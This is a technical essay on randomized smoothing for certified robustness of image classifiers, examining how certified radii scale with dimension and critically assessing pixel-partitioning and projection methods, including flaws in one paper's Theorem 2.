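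Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, regard this as indirect evidence because it bounds the size of the noise rather than the accuracy of the classifier. They prove that for any noise distribution, even one that changes with the input, a method that uses only the label probabilities cannot achieve nontrivial certified accuracy beyond an ℓp radius of order min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)). This limit is again of order 1/√d for ℓ∞, and it is constant for ℓ2, where the exponent is zero.

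The ℓ2 radius need not shrink as images get larger, but it does not grow either. The distance between an all-black and an all-white image is √d, so a constant radius is a smaller fraction of that distance as d increases.

A constant limit on the radius has to be relative to the distance between images, since multiplying every pixel value by ten would multiply every radius by ten. Higher resolution also increases this distance. Copying each pixel into a 2×2 square quadruples the dimension d and doubles the distance between any two images. Cohen and colleagues proved that the certified radius can double too, because a classifier that averages each square can tolerate twice the noise. They illustrate this with a hummingbird photograph that, with noise at σ = 0.5, is easy to recognise at 224×224 pixels and hard to recognise at 56×56.

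If resolution were the only difference between datasets, the radius would grow in proportion to √d. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image, so its radius would be seven times as large. At σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 46% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 29% at 1.5, compared with 43%, 22% and 8% on CIFAR-10. The radii on ImageNet are generally larger, but nowhere near seven times as large. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ImageNet, where the classifier has to choose among 1,000 labels instead of ten.

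### Does the ℓ2 radius fall as 1/√d?

Many descriptions of these results go further and present the ℓ2 radius itself as shrinking with d. In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) introduce the literature by saying that the largest certifiable radius vanishes as the dimension increases, and then give the rates for particular norms. Xia and colleagues, who use this problem to argue for splitting images, also describe the ℓ2 radius as diminishing with d.

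The statement goes back to a bound by Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues, in *Completing the Picture* (2021). It holds for any continuous noise distribution that is symmetric about zero, which means that every noise vector is as likely as its negative. Let Ψ(s) be the probability that the noise vector is shorter than s. The inverse Ψ⁻¹ then takes a probability and returns a length. The bound is

R < (5/√d) · Ψ⁻¹( p_A / (1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷) ).

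The proof constructs a classifier that has the observed vote share at x but is easy to attack. Its A-region is part of a ball around x, with a flat boundary on one side. A short perturbation straight towards this boundary reduces A's vote share to below half. As with the half-space, the vote share at x is not enough to rule out this classifier, so the certified radius cannot exceed the length of that perturbation.

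The bound stays at about 5σ as d grows because the square roots in its two factors cancel. The factor 5/√d falls, and a poster by Wu and colleagues summarizes the result as a radius that scales as O(1/√d). But the other factor grows with d, because a Gaussian noise vector has a length close to σ√d. The larger d is, the less this length varies in proportion to its size.

For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the bound is 2.65 for MNIST, 2.57 for CIFAR-10 and 2.51 for ImageNet. From MNIST to ImageNet, the number of pixel values grows 192-fold and the bound falls by 5%. The exact formula gives 1.16 in all three cases.

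For Gaussian noise, the bound adds nothing to that formula. It applies only when the vote share p_A is below 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷, and in that case the formula already limits the radius to 4.89σ. The bound is more useful for noise distributions without such a formula.

The radius declines with d when σ itself shrinks with d. The poster evaluates the bound for Gaussian noise with σ = 1/√d and p_A = 0.999. The noise vector then has a length of about 1 for any image size, and the exact radius is 3.09/√d, which is 0.11 for MNIST, 0.056 for CIFAR-10 and 0.008 for ImageNet. For ImageNet, however, σ would be 0.0026, less than one step on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

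The results of Cohen and colleagues weaken the case for this choice of σ, which would make sense if classifiers could tolerate only a fixed total length of noise. At σ = 0.5, their smoothed classifiers still labelled 66% of CIFAR-10 images and 57% of ImageNet images correctly, although the noise vector has a length of about 28 on CIFAR-10 and 194 on ImageNet.

Wu and colleagues extend their bound to larger p by replacing √d with d^(1 − 1/p). With Gaussian noise at fixed σ, this gives a bound of about 5σ/d^(1/2 − 1/p), the same rate as in the 2020 theorem for independent noise. As in the earlier results, the bound at fixed σ shrinks as d grows when p is above 2, but not when p = 2.

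### What a single vote share leaves out

Yang and colleagues' theorem does not rule out certificates that use more information about f. Such certificates could narrow the gap between the certified and the true radius when the decision boundary is curved.

Ettedgui and colleagues examined how the gap between the guaranteed and real vote shares depends on dimension. They used noise spread uniformly over a ball, and a base classifier whose wrong label occupies a cone with its tip at the input. If the cone is very narrow, an attacker gains almost nothing by moving the input into it. But a certificate based only on the vote share must cover the worst case, in which all the mass the shift removes from the ball belonged to the correct class, A. In high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so even a small shift leaves most of the original ball outside the shifted one.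 The guaranteed share of A can therefore fall towards zero while the real share hardly changes.

Real classifiers show signs of the same gap. If their decision boundaries were the worst case that the standard certificate assumes, widening the noise would lower the share of noisy samples assigned the correct label. Ettedgui and colleagues slightly widened the noise for three CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with uniform noise, and this share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. The standard certificate must therefore underestimate the classifiers' robustness on those images, though the test does not show by how much.

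They also proved that measuring f with enough different noise distributions brings the certificate as close as desired to the true answer. The extra noise is used only for measurement, so it does not change the smoothed classifier or its accuracy. In general, though, their construction divides the space into a grid of small cells and measures f on each one, and the number of cells grows exponentially with d.

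#### Double sampling

Li and colleagues add just one extra distribution. They measure the share of A under the usual smoothing noise and under a second kind of noise, such as the same noise restricted to vectors shorter than some length T. They then search for the worst classifier that matches both measurements.

Suppose A has 60% of the ordinary vote at σ = 0.5. The boundary of the worst half-space is then only 0.13 from x. That boundary passes close to the centre of any large ball around x, so A would also have only about 60% of the short noise vectors. If the second measurement shows that nearly all of them keep the label A, f cannot be this half-space. The votes that A loses must come mostly from long noise vectors, so A loses fewer votes than it would with the half-space when the noise shifts slightly.

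With two measurements, the half-space argument no longer gives the answer directly. The worst-case region contains the points where the shifted density lies below a weighted sum of the two measured densities. Li and colleagues find the two weights by binary search and allow for sampling and rounding errors so that the certificate remains valid.

The main theorem gives a radius of at least 0.02σ√d for sufficiently large d. At σ = 0.5, this expression is 0.55 for CIFAR-10 and 3.9 for ImageNet. For images, the radius cannot grow faster than √d, because no two images are more than √d apart.

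One of the theorem's two conditions concerns the shape of the noise. The squared length of an ordinary Gaussian vector at ImageNet size typically varies by only 0.4% around its average, so nearly all the noise vectors lie in a thin shell. Li and colleagues use a generalized Gaussian distribution with the same average squared length but many more short vectors. In the version they used on ImageNet, the squared length varies by about 50%. They proved that no certification method can reach a radius proportional to √d with ordinary Gaussian noise at fixed σ, so the change in shape is essential.

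The other condition is that f must give the correct label throughout a ball that holds a fixed share of ordinary Gaussian noise, except on a set of zero volume. Taken literally, this condition is strict. If a network's scores vary continuously, one clear adversarial example in the ball violates it, because the small region of wrong labels around that example has some volume. Li and colleagues found that a well-trained ImageNet classifier may meet the condition for a significant portion of inputs, but a finite sample cannot distinguish a tiny volume of wrong labels from none.

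The sampling problem returns here, because even if every short noise vector keeps the label A, the procedure can only conclude from n samples that the share is at least α^(1/n). In simulations using this weaker bound, the radius quickly stopped growing with √d, although it was still larger than the standard radius.

The practical gains were correspondingly modest. With 100,000 copies, half for each measurement, and plain training on noisy images, double sampling raised certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 13.7% to 18.7% on ImageNet and from 4.1% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10. At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, the gain was 1.4 percentage points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian noise with strong training and the standard certificate does as well as double sampling or slightly better. They attribute this partly to existing training methods, which were all designed for the standard certificate.

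*Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) extends the analysis to two wider families of noise. For one family, the certified radius approaches the standard formula as d increases, so any benefit from changing the noise shape this way disappears. The other family improves the constant in the √d bound.

#### A limit on how steeply the scores change

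Delattre and colleagues use a different kind of information, the Lipschitz constant L of the base classifier's scores. The classifier gives each label a score between 0 and 1, and smoothing averages these scores. L is the most a score can change per unit of distance. In the standard worst case, the score drops from 1 to 0 at the flat boundary. With a finite L, the drop needs a distance of at least 1/L, so shifting the cloud changes the average score more slowly and the certified radius is larger.

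The benefit depends on the ramp's width relative to the noise. With L = 4 and σ = 0.12, the ramp is about twice as wide as σ, and an image with a close vote gets a radius about 18% larger. With the same L and σ = 1.0, the gain is 0.3%. The gain also disappears as the average score approaches 1, so the images that already have large radii gain least.

Using this as a guarantee requires a proven upper limit on L. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives one, but it can be extremely loose. For ResNet-110, a standard network for CIFAR-10, trained with noise at σ = 0.5, the product is almost 10 billion, while a search for the steepest local change found about 19. A search may miss the steepest point, so its result cannot support a certificate. Delattre and colleagues therefore present their improved radii as approximations that help explain why smoothed classifiers resist attacks better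 than their certificates suggest. Even if 19 were a proven limit, the gain for that network at σ = 0.5 would be only about 0.05%.

### What partitioning could change

Partitioning mainly affects the trade-off between noise and accuracy. Averaging m pixel values with independent noise reduces the noise level from σ to σ/√m, while the σ in the radius formula stays the same. If the mean preserves the information the classifier needs, p_A rises and so does the radius. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), an overview of the dimension results, describes earlier work that improves the guarantees in theory by reducing the dimension of the input. That work relies on the manifold hypothesis, the idea that natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Averaging within groups is a simple form of this dimension reduction.

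Splitting an image into two halves shortens the noise vector in each half from σ√d to σ√(d/2), but the noise on each pixel value stays the same, and each classifier receives only half of the image.

Neither kind of partitioning adds information beyond vote shares or changes the r/√d conversion for an attacker who alters every pixel value slightly. The ceiling of 3.81σ for 100,000 copies also still applies to any single vote. That ceiling rises with σ, so if averaging let a classifier handle σ = 1.0 as well as it handled 0.5, the largest radius it could certify would increase from 1.9 to 3.8.

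## What does averaging groups of pixels do to the radius?

The simplest version of PPRS uses the same pixel groups for every image, such as a grid of 4×4 squares. Replacing each pixel of a noisy copy with the mean of its square removes most of the noise but also all the detail inside the square. The radius formula stays the same, so at a given noise level the radius grows only if averaging raises p_A.

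In their experiments, Goli and Farnia group pixels by the content of each image, which complicates the proof. With fixed groups, the proof is short and it is easier to see what averaging itself contributes.

### Less noise, less detail

For an image with d pixel values, averaging amounts to multiplying by a d×d matrix A. The entry in row i and column j is 1/k if pixel values i and j belong to the same group of k values, and 0 otherwise. The colour channels stay separate, so a 4×4 square of a colour image makes three groups of 16 values. (In this section the letter A stands for this matrix, except in p_A, the probability of the winning label.)

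Goli and Farnia define A with d rows and one column per group, but a matrix of that shape cannot multiply an image with d values. The proof in their appendix squares A, which requires A to be d×d. The d×d form also matches their description, because it returns an image of the original size.

Consider again the four-pixel image (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), with the first two pixels in one group and the last two in another. Averaging turns it into (0.45, 0.45, 0.7, 0.7). Averaging a second time changes nothing, so A² = A. The matrix is also symmetric, and these two properties make it an orthogonal projection. It splits any vector v into two perpendicular parts, the group means Av and the remainder v − Av, and by Pythagoras' theorem

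‖v‖₂² = ‖Av‖₂² + ‖v − Av‖₂².

Averaging therefore never makes a vector longer.

The noise in a group mean is the average of k independent draws with variance σ². Their sum has variance kσ², and dividing by k divides the variance by k², leaving σ²/k. The standard deviation falls from σ to σ/√k, and all k values in the group share the remaining error. With 4×4 squares, noise of σ = 0.5 falls to 0.125. The 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image form 192 groups, and the typical length of the noise vector falls from about 28 to about 7.

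To compare this gain with the lost detail, we can calculate how far the averaged copy is from the clean image x. With q groups, the expected squared distance is

‖x − Ax‖₂² + σ²q,

compared with σ²d for a noisy copy without averaging. The first term is the detail that averaging removes and the second is the noise that remains. With 4×4 squares, averaging brings the copy closer to x whenever the pixel values deviate from their group means by less than 0.97σ (as a root mean square over the image). At σ = 0.5 this limit is 0.48, and almost any image meets it, because values between 0 and 1 cannot deviate by more than 0.5 in this sense. At σ = 0.12 the limit is also about 0.12, and an image with strong fine texture can exceed it. We should therefore expect averaging to help more when the noise is strong.

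However, a smaller distance does not guarantee a correct label. Averaging over 4×4-pixel squares reduces a CIFAR-10 photograph to an 8×8 grid of tiles, and a classifier may fail to recognise a frog in it even without noise.

### A cylinder instead of a ball

Corollary 1 of Goli and Farnia's paper states the guarantee for a fixed partition. The smoothed classifier returns the same label for every perturbation δ with

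‖Aδ‖₂ ≤ σ · ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the base classifier with the averaging step included. If we again replace p_B with 1 − p_A, the right-hand side becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the usual radius R. (Strictly, the inequality should exclude the limit itself, where the vote can tie.)

The proof takes two steps. Because A² = A, for every noise vector ε

A(x + δ + ε) = A(x + Aδ + ε).

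The base classifier therefore receives the same averaged copies whether an attacker adds δ or only its group means Aδ, so the smoothed classifier gives x + δ and x + Aδ the same label. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues then guarantees that x + Aδ gets the same label as x whenever ‖Aδ‖₂ is less than R. This argument requires A to be the same before and after the attack.

The gain also depends on adding the noise before averaging, so that averaging shrinks the noise. Goli and Farnia's text describes this order, but the notation in Corollary 1, read literally, averages the image first and adds the noise afterwards, which would not shrink the noise at all.

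The perturbations that satisfy ‖Aδ‖₂ < R form a cylinder. It is a ball of radius R in the q directions that change group means, and it is unbounded in the other d − q directions, where the changes cancel within every group. On a CIFAR-10 image with 4×4 squares, an attacker could add 0.1 to every second pixel in a chessboard pattern and subtract 0.1 from the rest. This perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 5.5, far larger than any radius in the earlier tables, but the label stays the same because every group mean does.

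Averaging also shrinks changes that do not fully cancel. Changing one pixel value by t moves the mean of its group by t/k, and Aδ then has length t/√k. In a group of 16, even a change from black to white gives Aδ a length of only 0.25. With R = 0.5, the cylinder therefore covers any change to a single value, whereas an ordinary ball of the same radius covers only changes of up to half the range. In a random direction, the cylinder typically extends about √k times as far as the ball, or four times as far for 4×4 squares.

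An attacker does not choose directions at random, though. If δ shifts all the values in each group by the same amount, then Aδ = δ and averaging removes none of it. Making the whole image slightly brighter is one example, and raising some squares while lowering others is another. In these directions the cylinder ends at R. The largest ball that fits inside it has radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A),

exactly as in ordinary smoothing.

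The σ in this formula is the original noise level, although the classifier receives group means with noise of only σ/√k. For a single group, the certificate allows the mean to shift by (σ/√k)Φ⁻¹(p_A). The smallest perturbation that shifts the mean that far moves all k values by the same amount, so its length is √k times the shift, which is again σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

A better proof could not enlarge the cylinder without more information about f. For any δ with ‖Aδ‖₂ > R, the worst-case half-space classifier from the original theorem's proof can have its boundary perpendicular to Aδ. Averaging does not change this classifier's labels, so it is a possible base classifier for PPRS too. It has the observed vote share at x but a different smoothed label at x + δ.

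### When does the mean help?

The gain is easiest to calculate for images with only k pixels and two classes, with every pixel equal to +a in one class and −a in the other. Pixel values here are differences from mid-grey, so they can be negative.

A base classifier that uses only the first pixel is right when the noise does not flip that pixel's sign. This happens with probability Φ(a/σ), so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(Φ(a/σ)) = a. If PPRS averages all k pixels first, the standard deviation of the noise on the first pixel falls to σ/√k. This raises the probability to Φ(a√k/σ) and the radius to a√k.

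No classifier can have a robustness radius larger than a√k for both classes. The all-positive and all-negative images are 2a√k apart, so at least one of them is within a√k of a point where the label changes.

The gain depends on the pixels agreeing. If one pixel out of four has the opposite sign, the mean falls from a to a/2 and the radius falls from 2a to a, the same as for a classifier that uses one of the three correct pixels. With two of four pixels reversed, the mean is zero and the vote is tied. For a = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 the results are:

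| What the label depends on | Reversed pixels | p_A | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct pixel | any number | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Mean of 4 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Mean of 4 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Mean of 16 | 0 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Mean of 16 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Mean of 16 | 6 | 0.69 | 0.25 |

If j of the k pixels in a group are reversed, the radius is a(k − 2j)/√k. The share of reversed pixels at which the gain disappears rises with group size, from a quarter for k = 4 to three eighths for k = 16. In photographs, however, larger groups are more likely to combine an object with its background.

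Cohen and colleagues' result on image resolution gives the same factor of √4 = 2 for 2×2 squares. Their proof doubles σ and keeps p_A the same, while the example above keeps σ the same and raises p_A.

For any classifier with a flat decision boundary, there is a general formula. Let f label images by the sign of w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights. Averaging the image first has the same effect as averaging the weights, since w·Ax = Aw·x. The certified radius therefore changes from |w·x + b|/‖w‖₂ to

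|w·Ax + b| / ‖Aw‖₂.

If the pixels within each group of x are equal, then Ax = x and the numerator does not change. The denominator cannot grow, so averaging never lowers the radius of such an image. If the weights within each group are also equal, then Aw = w and the radius does not change.

The effect of averaging on the earlier four-pixel classifier, which uses the sign of x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄, depends on how the pixels are grouped. With pixels 1 and 3 in one group and 2 and 4 in the other, the weights within each group are equal, so the example image keeps its radius of 0.05. Grouping 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 makes the score zero for every image. No perturbation can then change the label, so the certificate is still valid, but the classifier is useless because it gives all images the same label.

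### Averaging adds no information

Suppose the base classifier in the example with k equal pixels adds up all the pixels instead of using only the first. Its radius is then already the largest possible, a√k, so averaging the pixels beforehand does not change it. Averaging helped the one-pixel classifier because that classifier did not use most of the available information.

This applies to every base classifier, because averaging and then classifying is one way of labelling noisy images. At a given σ and radius, we can match any certified accuracy reached with the averaging step by instead using a base classifier that computes the means internally. A convolutional network could in principle learn to do this, since its first layers take weighted sums of neighbouring pixels.

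The data processing inequality is the general principle that processing an observation cannot increase the information it carries about something else. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove a version for two-class classification. The best possible classifier of the processed data makes at least as many errors as the best possible classifier of the original data. The theorem concerns average error, so it allows the vote share to rise on some images if it falls on others.

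Processing can help real classifiers, which learn from a limited number of examples. Turgeman and Tirer study two classes whose examples form Gaussian clouds around opposite centres. Their classifier estimates the centres from training data and assigns each new example to the nearer one. They reduce the dimension with a projection that preserves the difference between the centres, as averaging does in the example with equal pixels. They estimate the classifier's error with a formula that is accurate in high dimensions. When the training examples are divided equally between the classes, the projection lowers this estimate for any finite number of examples.

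This gain is moderate when data are plentiful. With 10,000 training examples and a particular separation between the classes, going from 2,000 dimensions to 1,000 lowers the error in their formula from 26.0% to 24.5%, compared with a best possible error of 22.7%. The gain shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows.

Turgeman and Tirer found a similar pattern when they put a trained denoiser in front of an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10. They trained and tested the network on images with the same noise. Denoising reduced the errors, and as the number of training examples increased, the relative reduction first grew and then shrank. Part of the benefit may come from the 15,000 additional clean images used to train the denoiser.

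The largest gains should occur with classifiers that have never trained on noisy images. Turgeman and Tirer consider an improvement trivially expected in this case, because processing makes the test images more like those the classifier learned from. *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes training on noisy images as crucial for useful results with smoothing, but also proves that it helps only for some data distributions. A cleaning step can make up for much of the missing training. Salman and colleagues obtained large improvements with their denoiser, but could not match the noise-trained classifiers of Cohen and colleagues. Their results came close when they could use the classifier's internal workings to train the denoiser.

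Goli and Farnia used standard pre-trained ResNet-18 networks in their main comparison between PPRS and ordinary smoothing. If these networks were trained only on clean images, as their description suggests, the comparison measures the benefit of averaging where it should be largest. It would not show whether averaging improves on a network trained to handle the noise.

Training on noise still has drawbacks. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, point out that it makes training take more computation, can lower accuracy on clean images, and makes smoothing less useful as a defence for existing classifiers. Someone who cannot retrain a classifier can still put an averaging step in front of it, and a fixed grid needs no training of its own.

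### Larger volume, similar radius

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, tested a method with the same geometry as PPRS. Instead of group means they keep an image's principal components, the directions in which the training images vary most. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the image's coordinates along the chosen components.
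2. Add Gaussian noise to these coordinates.
3. Rebuild an image from the noisy coordinates.
4. Classify the rebuilt image.

Adding noise after the projection, as here, gives the same result as adding it to every pixel and then projecting. The components are perpendicular and have length 1, so Gaussian noise with level σ on the pixels gives independent Gaussian noise with level σ on each coordinate. Group averaging fits this scheme if each group has one coordinate, equal to the sum of its pixel values divided by √k.

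On CIFAR-10, Pfrommer and colleagues kept 450 of the 3,072 dimensions. They took networks trained with noise and trained them further on the projected images. Ordinary accuracy was 85.8%, compared with 87.8% for standard smoothing. On SVHN, a set of house-number photos, they kept 150 dimensions, and ordinary accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 92.6% for standard smoothing.

They compare the methods by the volume of the certified region, a measure that other researchers had already used for regions that are not balls. *ANCER* (Eiras and colleagues, 2021), a method that certifies stretched regions around each image, also uses it. For correctly classified images, the median volumes were:

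| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Projected smoothing | 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁸ |
| ANCER | 10⁻³⁸⁸¹ | 10⁻⁴⁰³¹ |
| Standard smoothing | 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ | 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰ |

The certified volume on CIFAR-10 is 1,202 orders of magnitude larger than that of standard smoothing. The paper's headline figure of 706 orders is relative to ANCER, whose certificates Pfrommer and colleagues took at face value although they consider them too optimistic. However, the certified radii, measured in the projected space, were "very similar" to those of standard smoothing.

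The two results are compatible because the volume of a ball in 3,072 dimensions is proportional to R³⁰⁷², so increasing the radius by 1% multiplies the volume by about 19 trillion. The median volume for standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 is that of a ball with radius 0.5. A ball with the volume reported for projected smoothing would have a radius of about 1.24. The difference of 1,202 orders of magnitude in volume is a factor of about 2.5 in radius. That factor is not guaranteed in every direction, because the cylinder gains its volume from the 2,622 directions that the projection discards and is no wider than before in the other 450.

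The way Pfrommer and colleagues calculate the volume separates it further from the radius. The full cylinder is infinite, so they count only the part inside the cube of valid images, and since that part is hard to measure they use a lower bound:

V₄₅₀(r) · (1 − 2r − 2t)²⁶²².

Here V₄₅₀(r) is the volume of a 450-dimensional ball of radius r, and r can be any value up to the certified radius. The number t depends on the image. It is 0 if the cylinder's axis passes through the centre of the cube and approaches 0.5 as the axis moves towards the surface.

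A larger r makes the first factor larger and the second smaller. The product is greatest at r = 450(1 − 2t)/6,144. For t = 0.4, which the paper gives as typical of natural images, this is about 0.015. Any image with a certified radius above 0.015 therefore gets the same volume, whether its radius is 0.1 or 1.0. For most images, the reported volume depends on the number of discarded dimensions and the image's position in the cube, and almost not at all on the radius.

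The projection removed 85% of the dimensions and all the noise in them, but the radii of networks trained on noise hardly increased. We would expect this if training had already taught the networks to ignore noise in those directions.

The additional region covers some attacks that work in practice. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an unsmoothed network trained on mildly noisy images, using only perturbations in the low-variance directions that hold 1% of the variation in CIFAR-10. These attacks succeeded about as often as an ordinary attack when allowed to change each pixel value by roughly four times as much. People could still easily recognise the altered images. An attack confined to the directions that projected smoothing discards has no effect on the smoothed classifier at any strength.

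They also tested smoothed classifiers against an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 32/255 and has a limited allowance, as an ℓ2 norm, in the high-variance directions. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| Allowance in high-variance directions | Standard smoothing | Projected smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 79% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 35% |

These figures measure accuracy under one attack, so they are not certified accuracies. Projected smoothing was more accurate in every row, but its accuracy more than halved as the allowance grew to 1.0. An attacker who knows which directions the method discards will concentrate on the others, where the guarantee covers only perturbations within the radius.

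The choice of directions also matters. When Pfrommer and colleagues projected onto 1,500 random directions instead of 450 principal components, the certificates were generally worse. A fixed grid of squares has a similar weakness because it averages across any edges that fall inside a square. Groups that follow the edges would lose less detail, but a perturbation could then change the groups, and the two-step proof above requires the same A on both sides.

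## Does the guarantee survive when the groups depend on the image?

The radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is valid if the program runs the segmentation algorithm on every noisy copy of the image. If the program instead runs it once, on the image it receives, and reuses the groups for all the copies, the same formula can give a radius that is far too large.

### Segmenting every copy or segmenting once

Suppose the program adds noise to the received image, finds groups in the noisy copy, replaces each pixel with the mean of its group and classifies the result. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues covers the segmentation as part of the base classifier because it uses only the noisy copy, however complicated it is. According to *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, this also holds when the steps after the noise are random.

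If the program instead segments the received image once, an attacker who alters the image can also alter the groups. For example, suppose an image has three pixels in a row, (0.2, 0.49, 0.8), and the rule groups the middle pixel with whichever neighbour is closer in value. The differences are 0.29 and 0.31, so it joins the left one, and averaging makes the first two values equal in every noisy copy. If the base classifier outputs "left" when the first two values are equal and "right" otherwise, all copies get the label "left", and at σ = 0.5 a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies gives a certified radius of 1.91. But raising the middle pixel from 0.49 to 0.51, a perturbation of length 0.02, moves it into the group on the right. Every copy then gets the label "right", so the certified radius is wrong.

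With fresh groups for each noisy copy, the same classifier returns "left" for only 50.4% of copies. The formula then gives a radius of 0.005. The shortest perturbation that changes the majority has length 0.008, so the certificate is valid, although with 100,000 copies the procedure would usually abstain.

Nobody would deploy that classifier, but a real network could exploit the same leak. An averaged copy consists of patches of uniform colour, and if the groups come from the received image, the patch outlines contain no noise. They may show a frog's shape clearly even when the colours inside them are very noisy. This raises p_A illegitimately, as a "denoiser" that keeps a copy of the original input would.

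Assuming that the groups stay as they were for the clean image does not make the guarantee hold for a deployed system. In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025), a method chooses a noise level for each pixel by looking at the image. The proof holds these noise levels at their values for the clean image x while the attacker adds δ. This is valid for a classifier with fixed noise levels, but a deployed system receives x + δ and cannot recover x. The paper's own prediction procedure generates the noise levels from whatever image arrives. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, had already shown that earlier methods with input-dependent noise lacked formal guarantees.

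### What fresh groups cost

Segmenting every copy preserves the guarantee within the ball of radius R, but not across the longer cylinder that fixed groups certify. For example, fixed squares completely cancel a chessboard pattern, but a segmentation algorithm may put the lighter and darker pixels into different groups, in which case none of the pattern cancels.

Averaging a group of k pixels can also leave more noise than σ/√k. That formula applies when the groups do not depend on the noise, but an algorithm that looks for similar pixels in a noisy copy will partly group them by their noise. In an extreme case, the image is uniformly grey and the algorithm divides each noisy copy into a lighter and a darker half. The mean of the lighter half is then about 0.8σ too high, no matter how many pixels it contains.

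The effect is milder for algorithms that also consider position. Goli and Farnia mainly use SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), which Jampani, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Superpixel Sampling Networks*, describe as follows:

1. Place the centres of the groups on a regular grid, with small adjustments.
2. Assign each pixel to the nearest centre, measuring distance by two position coordinates and three colour coordinates.
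3. Move each centre to the average position and colour of its pixels, then repeat from step 2.

If position has a large weight, the groups stay close to a grid and depend little on the noise, but they follow the edges of objects less closely. A larger weight on colour has the opposite effect. Edges are hardest to find at high noise levels, which is also where averaging could help most.

### Which procedure did Goli and Farnia use?

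The classifier appears to compute new groups for each noisy copy. The paper describes a classifier that "performs a partitioning of the noisy pixels", and the captions of the example images describe adding Gaussian noise and then applying SLIC. The paper also calculates each radius as σ times the confidence term, with no correction for groups that change. With super-pixels, this calculation is correct only if the program segments every noisy copy.

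The method most likely segments every noisy copy of the image, but the paper does not establish this. Its notation, read literally, puts the averaging before the noise, which conflicts with that reading, and the paper has no pseudocode to settle the order. If the method does segment every copy, the reported radii follow directly from the theorem of Cohen and colleagues.

Goli and Farnia nevertheless offer a separate result, Theorem 2, for groups that depend on the image. It has serious problems, and a reader might take it as the basis for the paper's certificates.

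### Theorem 2 and its premise

Let A_x be the averaging matrix for the groups that the algorithm finds in image x. The theorem assumes that for any two images x and x′

‖A_x − A_x′‖₂ ≤ ρ‖x − x′‖₂.

The norm of a matrix is the greatest length it can give to a vector of length 1, so ρ limits how quickly the averaging can change as the image changes. With R for the usual radius, the theorem concludes that the label stays the same for every perturbation δ with

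‖A_x δ‖₂ ≤ (1 − ρ)R.

Super-pixels cannot satisfy the premise. The pixels of an image can be divided into groups in only finitely many ways, so the matrices for any two different partitions differ by at least some positive amount c. By the premise, two images less than c/ρ apart must have the same groups. We can get from any image to any other in steps shorter than c/ρ, so all images must have the same groups. The premise therefore holds only for a fixed partition, where ρ can be zero and the theorem adds nothing to Corollary 1.

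Stored images leave a small loophole, because their pixel values change in steps of 1/255 and the argument needs arbitrarily small steps. The loophole does not help in practice. Moving one pixel from a group of k to a group of m changes the averaging matrix by

√( (k + m) / (k(m + 1)) ),

which is 0.43 for two groups of ten. If a single storage step in one pixel value can cause this move, ρ must be at least 0.43 × 255, or about 109. The factor 1 − ρ is then negative, so the theorem certifies nothing.

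### What the proof shows

Suppose we had a rule with a small ρ. The proof in the appendix would still not give the radius in the theorem. It ends with the condition

(1 + 3ρ)‖δ‖₂ ≤ R,

which allows perturbations of length up to R/(1 + 3ρ). This is smaller than (1 − ρ)R for every ρ between 0 and 2/3. At ρ = 1/3, the theorem promises 0.67R and the appendix gives 0.5R.

The appendix also bounds ‖δ‖₂, whereas the theorem bounds only ‖A_x δ‖₂. The theorem would therefore allow a chessboard pattern of any strength, because its mean within each group is zero. The proof does not support this, since a strong pattern can change the groups.

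The proof reaches the factor 1 + 3ρ by assuming that x and δ each have length at most 1. A mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has length 0.5 × √3,072, or about 28. Dividing all pixel values by 28 would not help, because ρ would then be 28 times as large.

We can see how much of this is repairable with a more direct argument. The appendix effectively treats averaging as a step before the noise, so the noisy copies form a cloud centred on A_x x. If the attacker adds δ, the centre moves by

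A_{x+δ}(x + δ) − A_x x = A_{x+δ}δ + (A_{x+δ} − A_x)x.

Averaging never lengthens a vector, so the first term is no longer than δ. By the premise, the second is no longer than ρ‖δ‖₂‖x‖₂. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues then guarantees the same label whenever

‖δ‖₂ < R / (1 + ρ‖x‖₂).

For images of length 1 or less, this is slightly better than (1 − ρ)R, so the factor in the theorem is justified for a ball but not for the cylinder. The length of x is the more serious problem.

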